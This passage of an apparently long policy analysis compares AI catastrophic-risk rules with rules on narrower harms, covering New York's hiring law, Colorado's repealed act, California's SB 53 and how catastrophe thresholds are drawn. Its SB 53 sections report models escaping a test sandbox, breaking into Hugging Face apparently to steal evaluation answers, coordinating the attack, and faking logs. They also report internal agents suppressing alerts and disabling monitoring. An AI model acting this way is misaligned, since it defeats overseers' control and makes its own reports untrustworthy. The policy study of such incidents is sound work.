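Even a good estimate for each step may miss some risks. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, notes that several models might be dangerous together even if each passes its own tests, and that AI might contribute to a war indirectly by starting an arms race. Testers who try to misuse a model can find dangers, but they can't prove that none remain.

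### Precaution and its limits

People who favor early action reply that uncertainty is no reason to wait if a mistake would be permanent. Kasirzadeh suggests applying the precautionary principle to the most capable systems. Under it, if an action might cause severe harm and scientists do not agree that it is safe, the people proposing it must show that it is. Developers would have to test their models for longer, release them in stages, and treat them as dangerous at lower levels of estimated risk.

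Critics answer that this reasoning multiplies invented probabilities by enormous stakes, and that it gives no guidance because it can justify anything. If someone values humanity's future at a billion billion dollars, a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of losing it outweighs any ordinary harm that costs less than $1 billion a year. The same arithmetic can also support the opposite policy, since there is some tiny chance that delaying AI would leave humanity without a defence against a pandemic that then destroys it.

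In the Fable dispute, Anthropic argued that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a general standard of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. A strict demand for proof of safety would have the same result. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to repair software.

Precaution is easier to defend if it applies only to dangers whose route to harm researchers can describe and have at least partly tested. Cyberattacks meet this condition, and so does help with biological weapons, although the evidence there is weaker. Extinction by unspecified means does not meet it. Loss of control meets it in part, because models have gone beyond their instructions, but researchers have not shown that models could keep power against determined opposition.

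How much a rule requires should also depend on the strength of the evidence. Incident reports, tests before release and better security are a small burden compared with the possible harm, and governments can drop them if the danger turns out to be small. They also produce information that forecasters lack. The evidence from 2026 is enough to justify requirements like these. A long pause or a general ban would place a much larger burden on people who benefit from AI, and the published tests and incidents do not come close to justifying one on their own. Someone who accepts the higher estimates of extinction risk might still support a ban, but that case rests mainly on argument and judgment.

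### Comparing two rules

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how likely a catastrophe must be before it deserves priority over a narrower harm. One rule, for frontier developers, cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 10 percent. Another, for lenders, cuts a $400 million yearly loss by 20 percent. That loss falls on 200,000 people, at $2,000 each.

The lending rule saves 20 percent of $400 million, or $80 million a year. If *p* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, the frontier rule saves on average

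*p* × 10% × $1 trillion = *p* × $100 billion

The two are equal when the yearly chance, *p*, is $80 million divided by $100 billion, or 0.08 percent (1 in 1,250). The frontier rule is worth more only if *p* is higher.

Experience can't settle whether the yearly risk reaches the 0.08 percent threshold, because ruling out a risk that high with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,700 years without a catastrophe. The 2022 tournament also asked how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The experts' median was 12 percent, or roughly 0.17 percent a year, and the superforecasters' was 2.13 percent, or roughly 0.03 percent a year, so the threshold falls between them. This comparison is rough, because a $1 trillion disaster would be far smaller than the one forecast and therefore more likely, while the risk in 2026 may be lower than the average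 for the century.

The threshold also moves with assumptions on which people reasonably disagree.

| Change to the example | Yearly chance at which the rules are equal |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.08% |
| The catastrophe counts ten times as much because some of its damage is permanent | 0.008% |
| The borrowers' losses count double because they are poor | 0.16% |
| The frontier rule costs $30 million a year and the lending rule $60 million | 0.05% |
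| The frontier rule reduces the chance by 1% instead of 10% | 0.8% |

Irreversibility favors the frontier rule more than any other factor does, but not every catastrophe is irreversible. The world could recover from a cyberattack that cost $1 trillion, about 1 percent of its yearly output, but not from extinction, whose harm cannot sensibly be measured in money.

Fairness can favor a rule that covers narrower harms or one limited to catastrophic risk. Losing $2,000 may cost a poor family its home. If the lender discriminates by race, many people would think the government should stop it regardless of the total loss. But the victims of a catastrophe might include people who never used AI and children who had no say.

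The calculation doesn't justify passing only one rule, because both can save more than they cost. With the costs in the table and a 0.04 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe, the lending rule saves $80 million and costs $60 million, a net gain of $20 million. The frontier rule saves $40 million and costs $30 million, a net gain of $10 million. The lending rule has the larger net gain, but both are worth having, and the legislature has to choose between them only if they need the same limited money, staff or votes. If the yearly chance were 0.02 percent, the frontier rule would save $20 million, which is less than it costs, with or without the lending rule.

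The 10 percent reduction may be the hardest figure to defend. The value of a frontier law depends as much on how far it lowers the chance of a catastrophe as on how high that chance is, which is what legislators often argue about. A law that only required developers to publish their existing practices might lower the chance by much less than 10 percent.

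## What enacted rules have achieved and cost

An accountability rule does little good unless companies follow it, someone checks that they do, and they behave differently as a result. New York City's law on hiring software has been in force since July 2023 and California's SB 53 since January 2026, so both have some record to judge. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the broadest American attempt to regulate biased decisions, but legislators replaced it weeks before companies had to comply.

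### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

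The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no passing score, however, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though it still risks an ordinary discrimination suit. The audit also leaves out age, so the retail chain's software could do well on it while marking down every older applicant.

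For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The missing audits may not mean widespread disobedience. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other considerations. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and they don't have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, considers its tool exempt, or has no tool at all. Wright and colleagues named this problem "null compliance".

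Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by that measure. But an employer with a worse result had good reason to drop the tool, decide that the law didn't cover it, or risk a small fine instead of publishing. Only dropping the tool would have helped applicants, and the posted audits don't show how many employers took each course.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. It received two complaints in two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists, and most of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 line never reached the right department. The department looked at 32 companies and found one problem. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*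 (2026) reports that DiNapoli's staff found 17 potential violations in the same group. The auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

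The audits themselves have weaknesses that better enforcement would not fix. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can also leave out some historical data if they disclose the choice. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) studied the audits that employers had obtained and reported problems with the reliability of the data, the groups covered and the impact ratio itself. Their firm sells software for running these audits, so they know the subject well but also have a product to promote.

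This poor record counts against the law's definitions and enforcement more than against regulating hiring software. If the city required every large employer to state whether it uses a screening tool, inspectors would at least know which employers to check. The posted audits can't show whether hiring in New York became fairer. Researchers would have to compare who got interviews before and after the law took effect, and the law doesn't require employers to publish that data.

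### Colorado's act, from passage to repeal

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in May 2024. The act created a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and required risk management programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of a "complex compliance regime", and soon formed a working group to revise the act. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, they only postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026.

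Industry groups had pressed for changes from the start. In April 2026 xAI brought its First Amendment challenge, which also claimed that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The state's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. The resulting court order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, barred him from opening an investigation until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also applied to any replacement that legislators passed in that session. xAI therefore stopped enforcement without a ruling on its arguments.

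Both houses passed the replacement, SB 26-189, by large majorities, and Polis signed it on May 14. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The lawsuit probably made legislators act faster, but Polis and the industry had been asking for a lighter law for almost two years before xAI sued.

| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management program | Yes | No |
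| Impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice that software is involved | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an unfavorable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Right to correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Right of individuals to sue under the act | No | No |

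SB 26-189 still applies to decisions about jobs, schooling, loans, housing, insurance, health care and public benefits. Morrison Foerster notes that it remains unusually broad for an American state law, since most states regulate one use of AI at a time. Colorado kept most of the law's scope and removed its most demanding duties, as California did in moving from SB 1047 to SB 53.

If the retail chain rejected an older applicant in Colorado under the new law, it would have to explain the decision and the software's part in it. She could correct errors in her data and ask for a person to reconsider, and that person must have the authority to overrule the software and may not simply defer to it. Connecticut's SB 5 gives her none of these rights. But the explanation Colorado requires would cover only her case, and the chain would no longer have to assess whether the software treated older people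 worse as a group. The 2024 act's impact assessments might have caught such a difference.

The new law also has more detailed rules on who pays. In a discrimination case, Colorado courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and neither can shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other by contract. This helps a chain whose vendor has better lawyers. Developers are generally not liable if a customer uses their product in a way they did not intend or document.

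EPIC objects that the legislature removed the act's main safety and testing requirements and exempted many of the businesses most likely to use software to make such decisions. For example, health care providers covered by federal privacy law are largely exempt, and insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms generally count as compliant. EPIC also criticizes the lack of a private right to sue. The lack of this right is not new, but it matters more if only the attorney general can enforce the act and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

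Colorado's repeal of its AI law shows that a broad law can lose political support before it takes effect. Opponents of broad AI rules sometimes cite the repeal as proof that such rules don't work, but it is not evidence about the law's duties, which never took effect. No company had to complete an impact assessment, so nobody learned whether the assessments would have uncovered bias or how much they would have cost.

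### SB 53 since January 2026

The largest developers have met SB 53's most visible requirement, which is to publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published in August 2024, found the same basic design in each policy it studied. The company names dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, then tests its models for them and promises stronger security and safeguards if a model comes close.

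The companies' promises within this design vary a great deal. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits. xAI's August 2025 framework set its limit on dishonesty at lying less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that critics had also faulted xAI for opaque safety testing. xAI did at least choose a number that someone could check, unlike some of the other companies. The institute complains more generally that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

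According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if a model crossed certain thresholds. SB 53 allows such changes if the company discloses them, and it may even encourage them, since a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Competition also gives companies a reason to promise less, and the timing of the changes alone doesn't show whether the law or competition caused them.

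The first public accusation of a violation came in February, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for whether a model could work this way. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

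OpenAI may have been right about what it meant. But if a company writes the rule it must follow, vague wording benefits the company, and a prosecutor would have to prove what that wording required. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### The Hugging Face hack

A more serious test came in the summer, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, in an isolated part of its network. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the evaluation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an investigation by METR found that about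 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. Some had faked parts of their activity logs.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The law's clause on models that deceive their developers requires no injury. It exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but that exception arguably didn't apply because OpenAI was measuring hacking. For the clause to apply, the state would still have had to conclude that the faked logs showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

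*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. By that standard the episode went badly, since the public learned of the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed other incidents, which SB 53 did not cover either, according to Mission Local. The Carnegie report recommends that California make sure companies tell the government enough about serious incidents.

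State Senator Wiener says SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the hack. He had political and personal reasons to defend the bill, since he was running for Congress and the veto had defeated him, but part of his argument is sound. The bill required outside auditors, and one of them might have asked why a single software flaw could give a model with its filters off access to the internet. Whether one would have asked is a guess. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, responded to the hack by calling for California to strengthen that law. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

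The state's main enforcement effort has relied on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued, accusing the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and deception, both of which California law recognized long before anyone regulated frontier models. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, which could cost far more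 than SB 53's $1 million fines. OpenAI says he has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

This gives limited support to people who would rely on existing law, because Bonta acted after the attack and after OpenAI had described it in public. His complaint also relies on OpenAI's October admission that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. That happened in ordinary internal use, so it seems closer to what SB 53 requires companies to report. If OpenAI did report it to the state, the public would not know, because the reports are confidential.

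Apart from such admissions, California has few ways of finding a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the state must depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Tips may also be scarce. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, and the final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something wrong would have to rely on general employment law for protection. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

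Even full compliance would not show that SB 53 prevents catastrophes, because they are so rare that eleven months without one prove very little. Researchers could in principle judge Local Law 144 by counting interviews, but they have to judge SB 53 by intermediate effects, such as whether it reveals near misses or makes companies fix weak security. Reason Foundation's mostly favorable *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality unless the state analyzes them and shares what it learns.

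### Auditors and the companies that choose them

New York City's hiring law and Illinois's frontier law both rely on outside auditors. Under both laws, the audited company hires the auditor, who may lose a client by reporting bad news.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had independent teams repeat the measurements. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulates, but the teams found that 59 percent did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors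 were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

AI auditors could face a stronger temptation to be lenient. Another team can repeat a particulate reading, but an auditor deciding whether a laboratory followed its own protocol has to interpret documents and trust the staff who provide them. The United States has only about five frontier laboratories, so an auditor that offends one may lose a fifth of its market. Auditors also have a reason to be strict, because a firm known for approving everything would be of little use to a laboratory that wanted to reassure the public.

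Evaluators can depend on companies for access as well as money. METR has a policy of not taking payment from the companies it evaluates, but it needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face hack. According to Mission Local, METR and its partner Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the problem, so from their report the public learned a good deal about the models but much less about the company.

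The Gujarat design would be fairly easy to copy. A state could assign auditors to developers, set the fee, and pay it from a charge on the industry, which is how New York will fund its new office. It would also have to give auditors a legal right to the records they need. Hiring tools involve many more employers and simpler tests, so random rechecks of a small sample might be enough.

### What compliance costs

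Cost estimates for rules on narrower harms mostly come from governments deciding whether to adopt the rules. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the AI Act's high-risk duties would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000. Having someone verify compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5 to 9 percent of the price. These figures were calculated by listing the tasks each duty would involve and multiplying the hours by typical wages. A quality management system would cost much more, an estimated €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had to build one from nothing. A startup with one product can't spread that cost over many products as a large supplier can.

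The cost of a rule can depend as much on how many businesses it covers as on what each has to do. California's privacy agency has written rules on automated decisions that, like Colorado's new law, rely largely on notices and individual rights. In 2025 its staff estimated that an early draft would cost businesses $834 million in the first year. The agency then narrowed the draft so that about 90 percent of those businesses no longer had to comply, and the estimate fell to $143 million.

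All these estimates are forecasts, not records of what companies spent. The US Chamber of Commerce, which put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", opposed mandatory audits. Its figure seems high for Local Law 144, whose central calculation is a ratio of two percentages that software can produce automatically. Companies that prepared early for Colorado's 2024 act may also have paid for assessment programs that the state then decided not to require, a cost that none of these estimates include.

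Dollar estimates for frontier laws are harder to find, so this paragraph uses an invented example. Suppose a developer just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million employs 20 people, at $400,000 each, to test for catastrophic risks and write the required documents. That would cost $8 million a year, or about 1.6 percent of revenue. Five such developers would spend $40 million. Each would pay far more than a restaurant that had to send notices to job applicants, but the five together would pay much less than the privacy agency's estimate for its narrowed rules.

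SB 53's true cost is probably lower, because the leading laboratories already employed such people. The law improves safety most at developers that had been doing less, and at any that would otherwise have stopped. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right way to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

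## Whether the law can separate catastrophic harm from accumulated small harm

A law that covers only catastrophic risk has to set a threshold for catastrophe. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds in California, New York and Illinois all apply only to harm from "a single incident". The single-incident requirement may matter more than either number, because software can cause small harms to many people that add up over time.

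### A $2 billion loss that may not count

Suppose people use a frontier model to prepare their tax returns, and a flaw makes it overlook a common deduction. Over a year, two million people lose $1,000 each, for a total of $2 billion. That is twice the statutory figure, but the losses happen on different days and in separate conversations. The developer could call them two million incidents of $1,000 each. A state attorney general could reply that the flaw was the incident and the losses were its results. The definition doesn't settle who is right.

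The legislative history of SB 53 favors the developer. In July 2025 the bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September lawmakers had cut the phrase to "a single incident", and a court could infer that they meant to leave out harm spread over many events. The developer would probably win anyway, because the harm must also come from conduct on the statute's list, which includes help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, and an escape from human control, but not bad tax advice.

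Two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, left the single-incident condition out of the discussion draft they published in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's definition otherwise largely matched the states' definitions. If the list of conduct stayed the same, the tax losses would still not count. Theft by false pretense is on the list, so if AI agents acting without human oversight tricked two million people out of $1,000 each, the thefts could together count as a catastrophe under the draft, while under the state laws they might remain separate small crimes. The draft might also have covered a thousand cyberattacks costing $2 million each, which published tests of AI hacking make easier to imagine than one enormous attack.

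Without the condition, someone has to decide which harms to add together. If a model has 500 million users and one in nine million comes to serious harm, about 55 people are seriously harmed. A total with no limit on time or cause would reflect a product's popularity as much as its danger. A legislature could instead have the law count together harms that occur within a year and share a cause, such as one flaw or one scheme. The tax losses would then count as one event, but unrelated mistakes by the same model would not.

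The draft's sponsors returned to the states' wording in their follow-up bill, the FRONTIER Act, which requires a single incident. They introduced it on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines 22 terms but not "incident".

The dollar figure doesn't separate harm that courts can repair from harm they can't. The tax losses could reasonably be left to ordinary law, since a large developer could afford to pay $2 billion and a class action could return the money if somebody noticed the pattern. But a company could also repay the victims of a $1 billion theft, which the statutes do count. Courts can't repair deaths, whether they happen together or months apart.

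### Small harms that weaken a society

Small harms could also combine into something much worse than their total. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view. She contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which many lesser disruptions weaken a society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

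The process begins with local problems, such as fabricated news, lost jobs and security breaches. These spread through the links between institutions, much as one power station's failure can overload others. Then they reinforce one another. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government watches them more closely. Eventually institutions become too weak to correct their own failures, and they collapse after a shock they would once have survived.

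Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people no longer know which news or officials to trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, riots spread, and governments distracted by their own crises can't organize a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

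SB 53's definition could cover the cyberattack in this scenario, but not the years of lost jobs and lost trust that made it so destructive. A developer that assessed only the attack might reasonably expect people to restore power and recover.

The problem with the accumulative view is that almost any harm can count as existential. For example, a biased hiring tool reduces trust in employers, which weakens institutions, and they might then not survive the next shock. Kasirzadeh replies that only "critically significant" social risks count, and accepts that some social risks have no existential implications. She suggests setting the threshold with risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and regular monitoring, but leaves the threshold itself to later research. Her account gives legislators a reason to worry about combinations of harms, but they can't yet use it to tell which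 combinations are dangerous.

She also considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that such scenarios underestimate how people respond. He criticizes both Kasirzadeh's account and a related one, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Kulveit and colleagues, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and government. He argues that both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it, such as protest, political conflict or a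 change in public attitudes. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and asks when corrections would stop working. But the Dutch benefits scandal supports Jedlička's general point, since it brought down a government, though too late for many families.

Kasirzadeh proposes that a central authority oversee the most advanced models while regulators in each field monitor smaller harms and share what they find, as financial regulators do to detect threats to the whole banking system. A government could adopt this without first proving the most extreme version of her argument, that smaller harms such as biased hiring might together end civilization.

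### Harm that no single system causes

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that discrimination and exclusion often emerge from the way models, institutions and users interact, even when none of them is a problem alone. Rules that sort individual systems into risk categories can therefore miss these harms. Companies also adapt to the categories, for example by splitting a high-risk product into parts that each look harmless.

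Suppose, for example, that ten lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is one in 10 billion. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is one in ten, so 100,000 out of a million qualified applicants would be rejected by every lender. An auditor who checked any one lender would find the same 10 percent error rate in both cases, and would have to compare the lenders' decisions to see the difference.

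Responsibility can also be hard to assign when agents fail together. In the Hugging Face hack, the hundreds of agents all ran on one company's models, so the public knew whom to question. But suppose trading agents from a dozen developers react to one another's sales and cause a stock market crash. Each developer could test its own model alone and find nothing wrong. The crash wouldn't count under SB 53 however large it was, because the statute excludes lost share value from property damage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If the agents shut down a power grid instead, the damage might count, but each developer could deny that its model had materially contributed.

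Paz recommends mapping how the organizations involved affect one another and simulating a rule's effects before adopting it. A developer can't do much of this alone because it doesn't have its competitors' records. Emergent harm is therefore a better reason to give a regulator data from many companies than to make each company assess more risks. Even a broad law like the EU's AI Act could classify every lender's software as high-risk and still miss an error common to all of the software.

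### One chatbot and many users

Suppose an update makes a chatbot encourage suicide, and 51 of its users die over the next six months. The deaths have one cause and exceed the number set by the frontier law. But they happen separately, and encouraging suicide is not on the law's list of covered conduct. A prosecutor could argue that a person who sent the same messages would be guilty of murder, but California generally treats encouraging a suicide as a different crime. The frontier law would probably not count any of the deaths toward a catastrophe.

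A rule that added up harms with a common cause would solve half of this problem and a longer list of conduct would solve the rest, but neither would help much if nobody could identify a harmful message. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps repeating them. The user may gradually find it harder to consider other views.

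Li and colleagues call the failure to look for such patterns "trajectory neglect". They offer the example as a possibility, not as proof that chatbots have this effect. Studies have even found that AI companions can briefly reduce loneliness, though a product that helps users on average could still harm a small group of them. To find out, researchers would have to follow users over time, which a test before release can't do.

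Large-scale manipulation combines these difficulties. A model that slightly changed the political views of 50 million people might affect an election without killing anyone or damaging any property. Europe's Code of Practice makes developers assess harmful manipulation. The American frontier laws leave it out, which makes them easier to enforce but means they don't require developers to look for it.

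### Four ways to draw the line

Legislators have mainly used four kinds of threshold, often in combination. The table shows the errors each would cause if a law relied on it alone.

| Threshold | What it misses | What it includes by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and dollars in one incident | Harm spread over many events; damage to institutions | Large thefts that a company could repay |
| List of hazards | Dangers that nobody foresaw; honest errors | Petty crimes by AI agents |
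| Computing power | Small, specialized models that are dangerous | Large models with no dangerous abilities |
| Company size | Capable models from small or new companies | Harmless models from rich companies |

A list of hazards can omit even well-known dangers. The only cyberattacks SB 53 lists are unsupervised ones, so it would arguably not cover a hacker who directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital. The July 2025 version of the bill had covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The FRONTIER Act narrows the gap by adding help with cyber weapons to the list, if the help isn't publicly available. According to CSIS, SB 1047 was more flexible, with a clause for grave harm to public safety and security. Such a clause can cover unforeseen harms, but a developer can't know in advance what it includes.

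Computing power is easier to define than to check from outside. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's tracking put only three models above California's threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between the European threshold and California's. Mythos Preview, which had alarmed governments a month earlier, was not among the three, perhaps only because outsiders lacked the information to estimate how much computing power Anthropic had used.

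Laws also differ in whether officials can regulate models below the threshold. The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. They could therefore exempt companies as training grew more expensive, but would need Congress to act if a model that was cheap to train turned out to be dangerous.

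Thresholds based on cost and revenue have similar weaknesses. A Michigan bill would cover models that cost more than $5 million in computing if the developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year. CSIS thinks the aim is to include models like DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large if it has earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. SB 53 requires $500 million in revenue in one year, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers could meet the FRONTIER Act's test but not SB 53's. A laboratory that had sold nothing would meet neither test, even if it had spent $10 billion.

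### What certainty is worth

Defenders of these thresholds can reply that an imperfect line is better than a vague one. A company needs to know whether a law applies before it hires staff and plans a training run, and a prosecutor needs something specific to prove. Under the sensible criteria in the July 2025 version of SB 53, the test for which developers to cover should be simple, a company should be able to apply it before training a model, and outsiders should be able to verify the result.

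Computing power meets the first two criteria fairly well, and revenue is simple to measure even if a private company doesn't publish it. But nobody can count deaths and damage in advance, so a developer has to judge whether its model creates a "foreseeable and material risk" of reaching the figures set for them, however precise those figures look.

But SB 53 covers companies based on computing power and revenue, not the casualty figures. A legislature could therefore include harms with a common cause without leaving any company unsure whether the law applied to it. Developers would have more to look for, and some uncertainty about which harms shared a cause.

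That uncertainty would matter more under a stricter law. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside organizations would assess whether the largest developers' safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines a level of risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Assessors would already find it hard to compare medical advances with the chance of an attack. If they also had to weigh millions of small losses, two competent assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

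A bright line also gives companies a reason to stop just short of it, which follows from Paz's argument about adaptation. Graded duties reduce that incentive. Europe's Code of Practice, for example, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A dispute over how to classify an event then affects the deadline more than whether the developer has to report it.

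American legislators could borrow this idea without calling every widespread error a catastrophe. They could keep the single-incident test for the heaviest duties and require a short report on any flaw that a developer knows has seriously harmed, say, 50 people or cost users $10 million in a year. The developer of the tax software would have to report the flaw once about 10,000 people had lost $1,000 each, if it knew of the flaw by then. If losses accrued evenly, they would reach that point in about two days, and a prompt correction could spare nearly all of the other 1,990,000 people.

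## Whether a federal catastrophic-risk law should override state rules on other harms

A state can make developers report widespread small harms only if Congress leaves it free to do so. Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. The harms that a federal AI law requires companies to address can therefore differ from the subjects on which it stops states from acting. For example, Congress can require companies to address only catastrophic risks and still bar states from regulating narrower harms.

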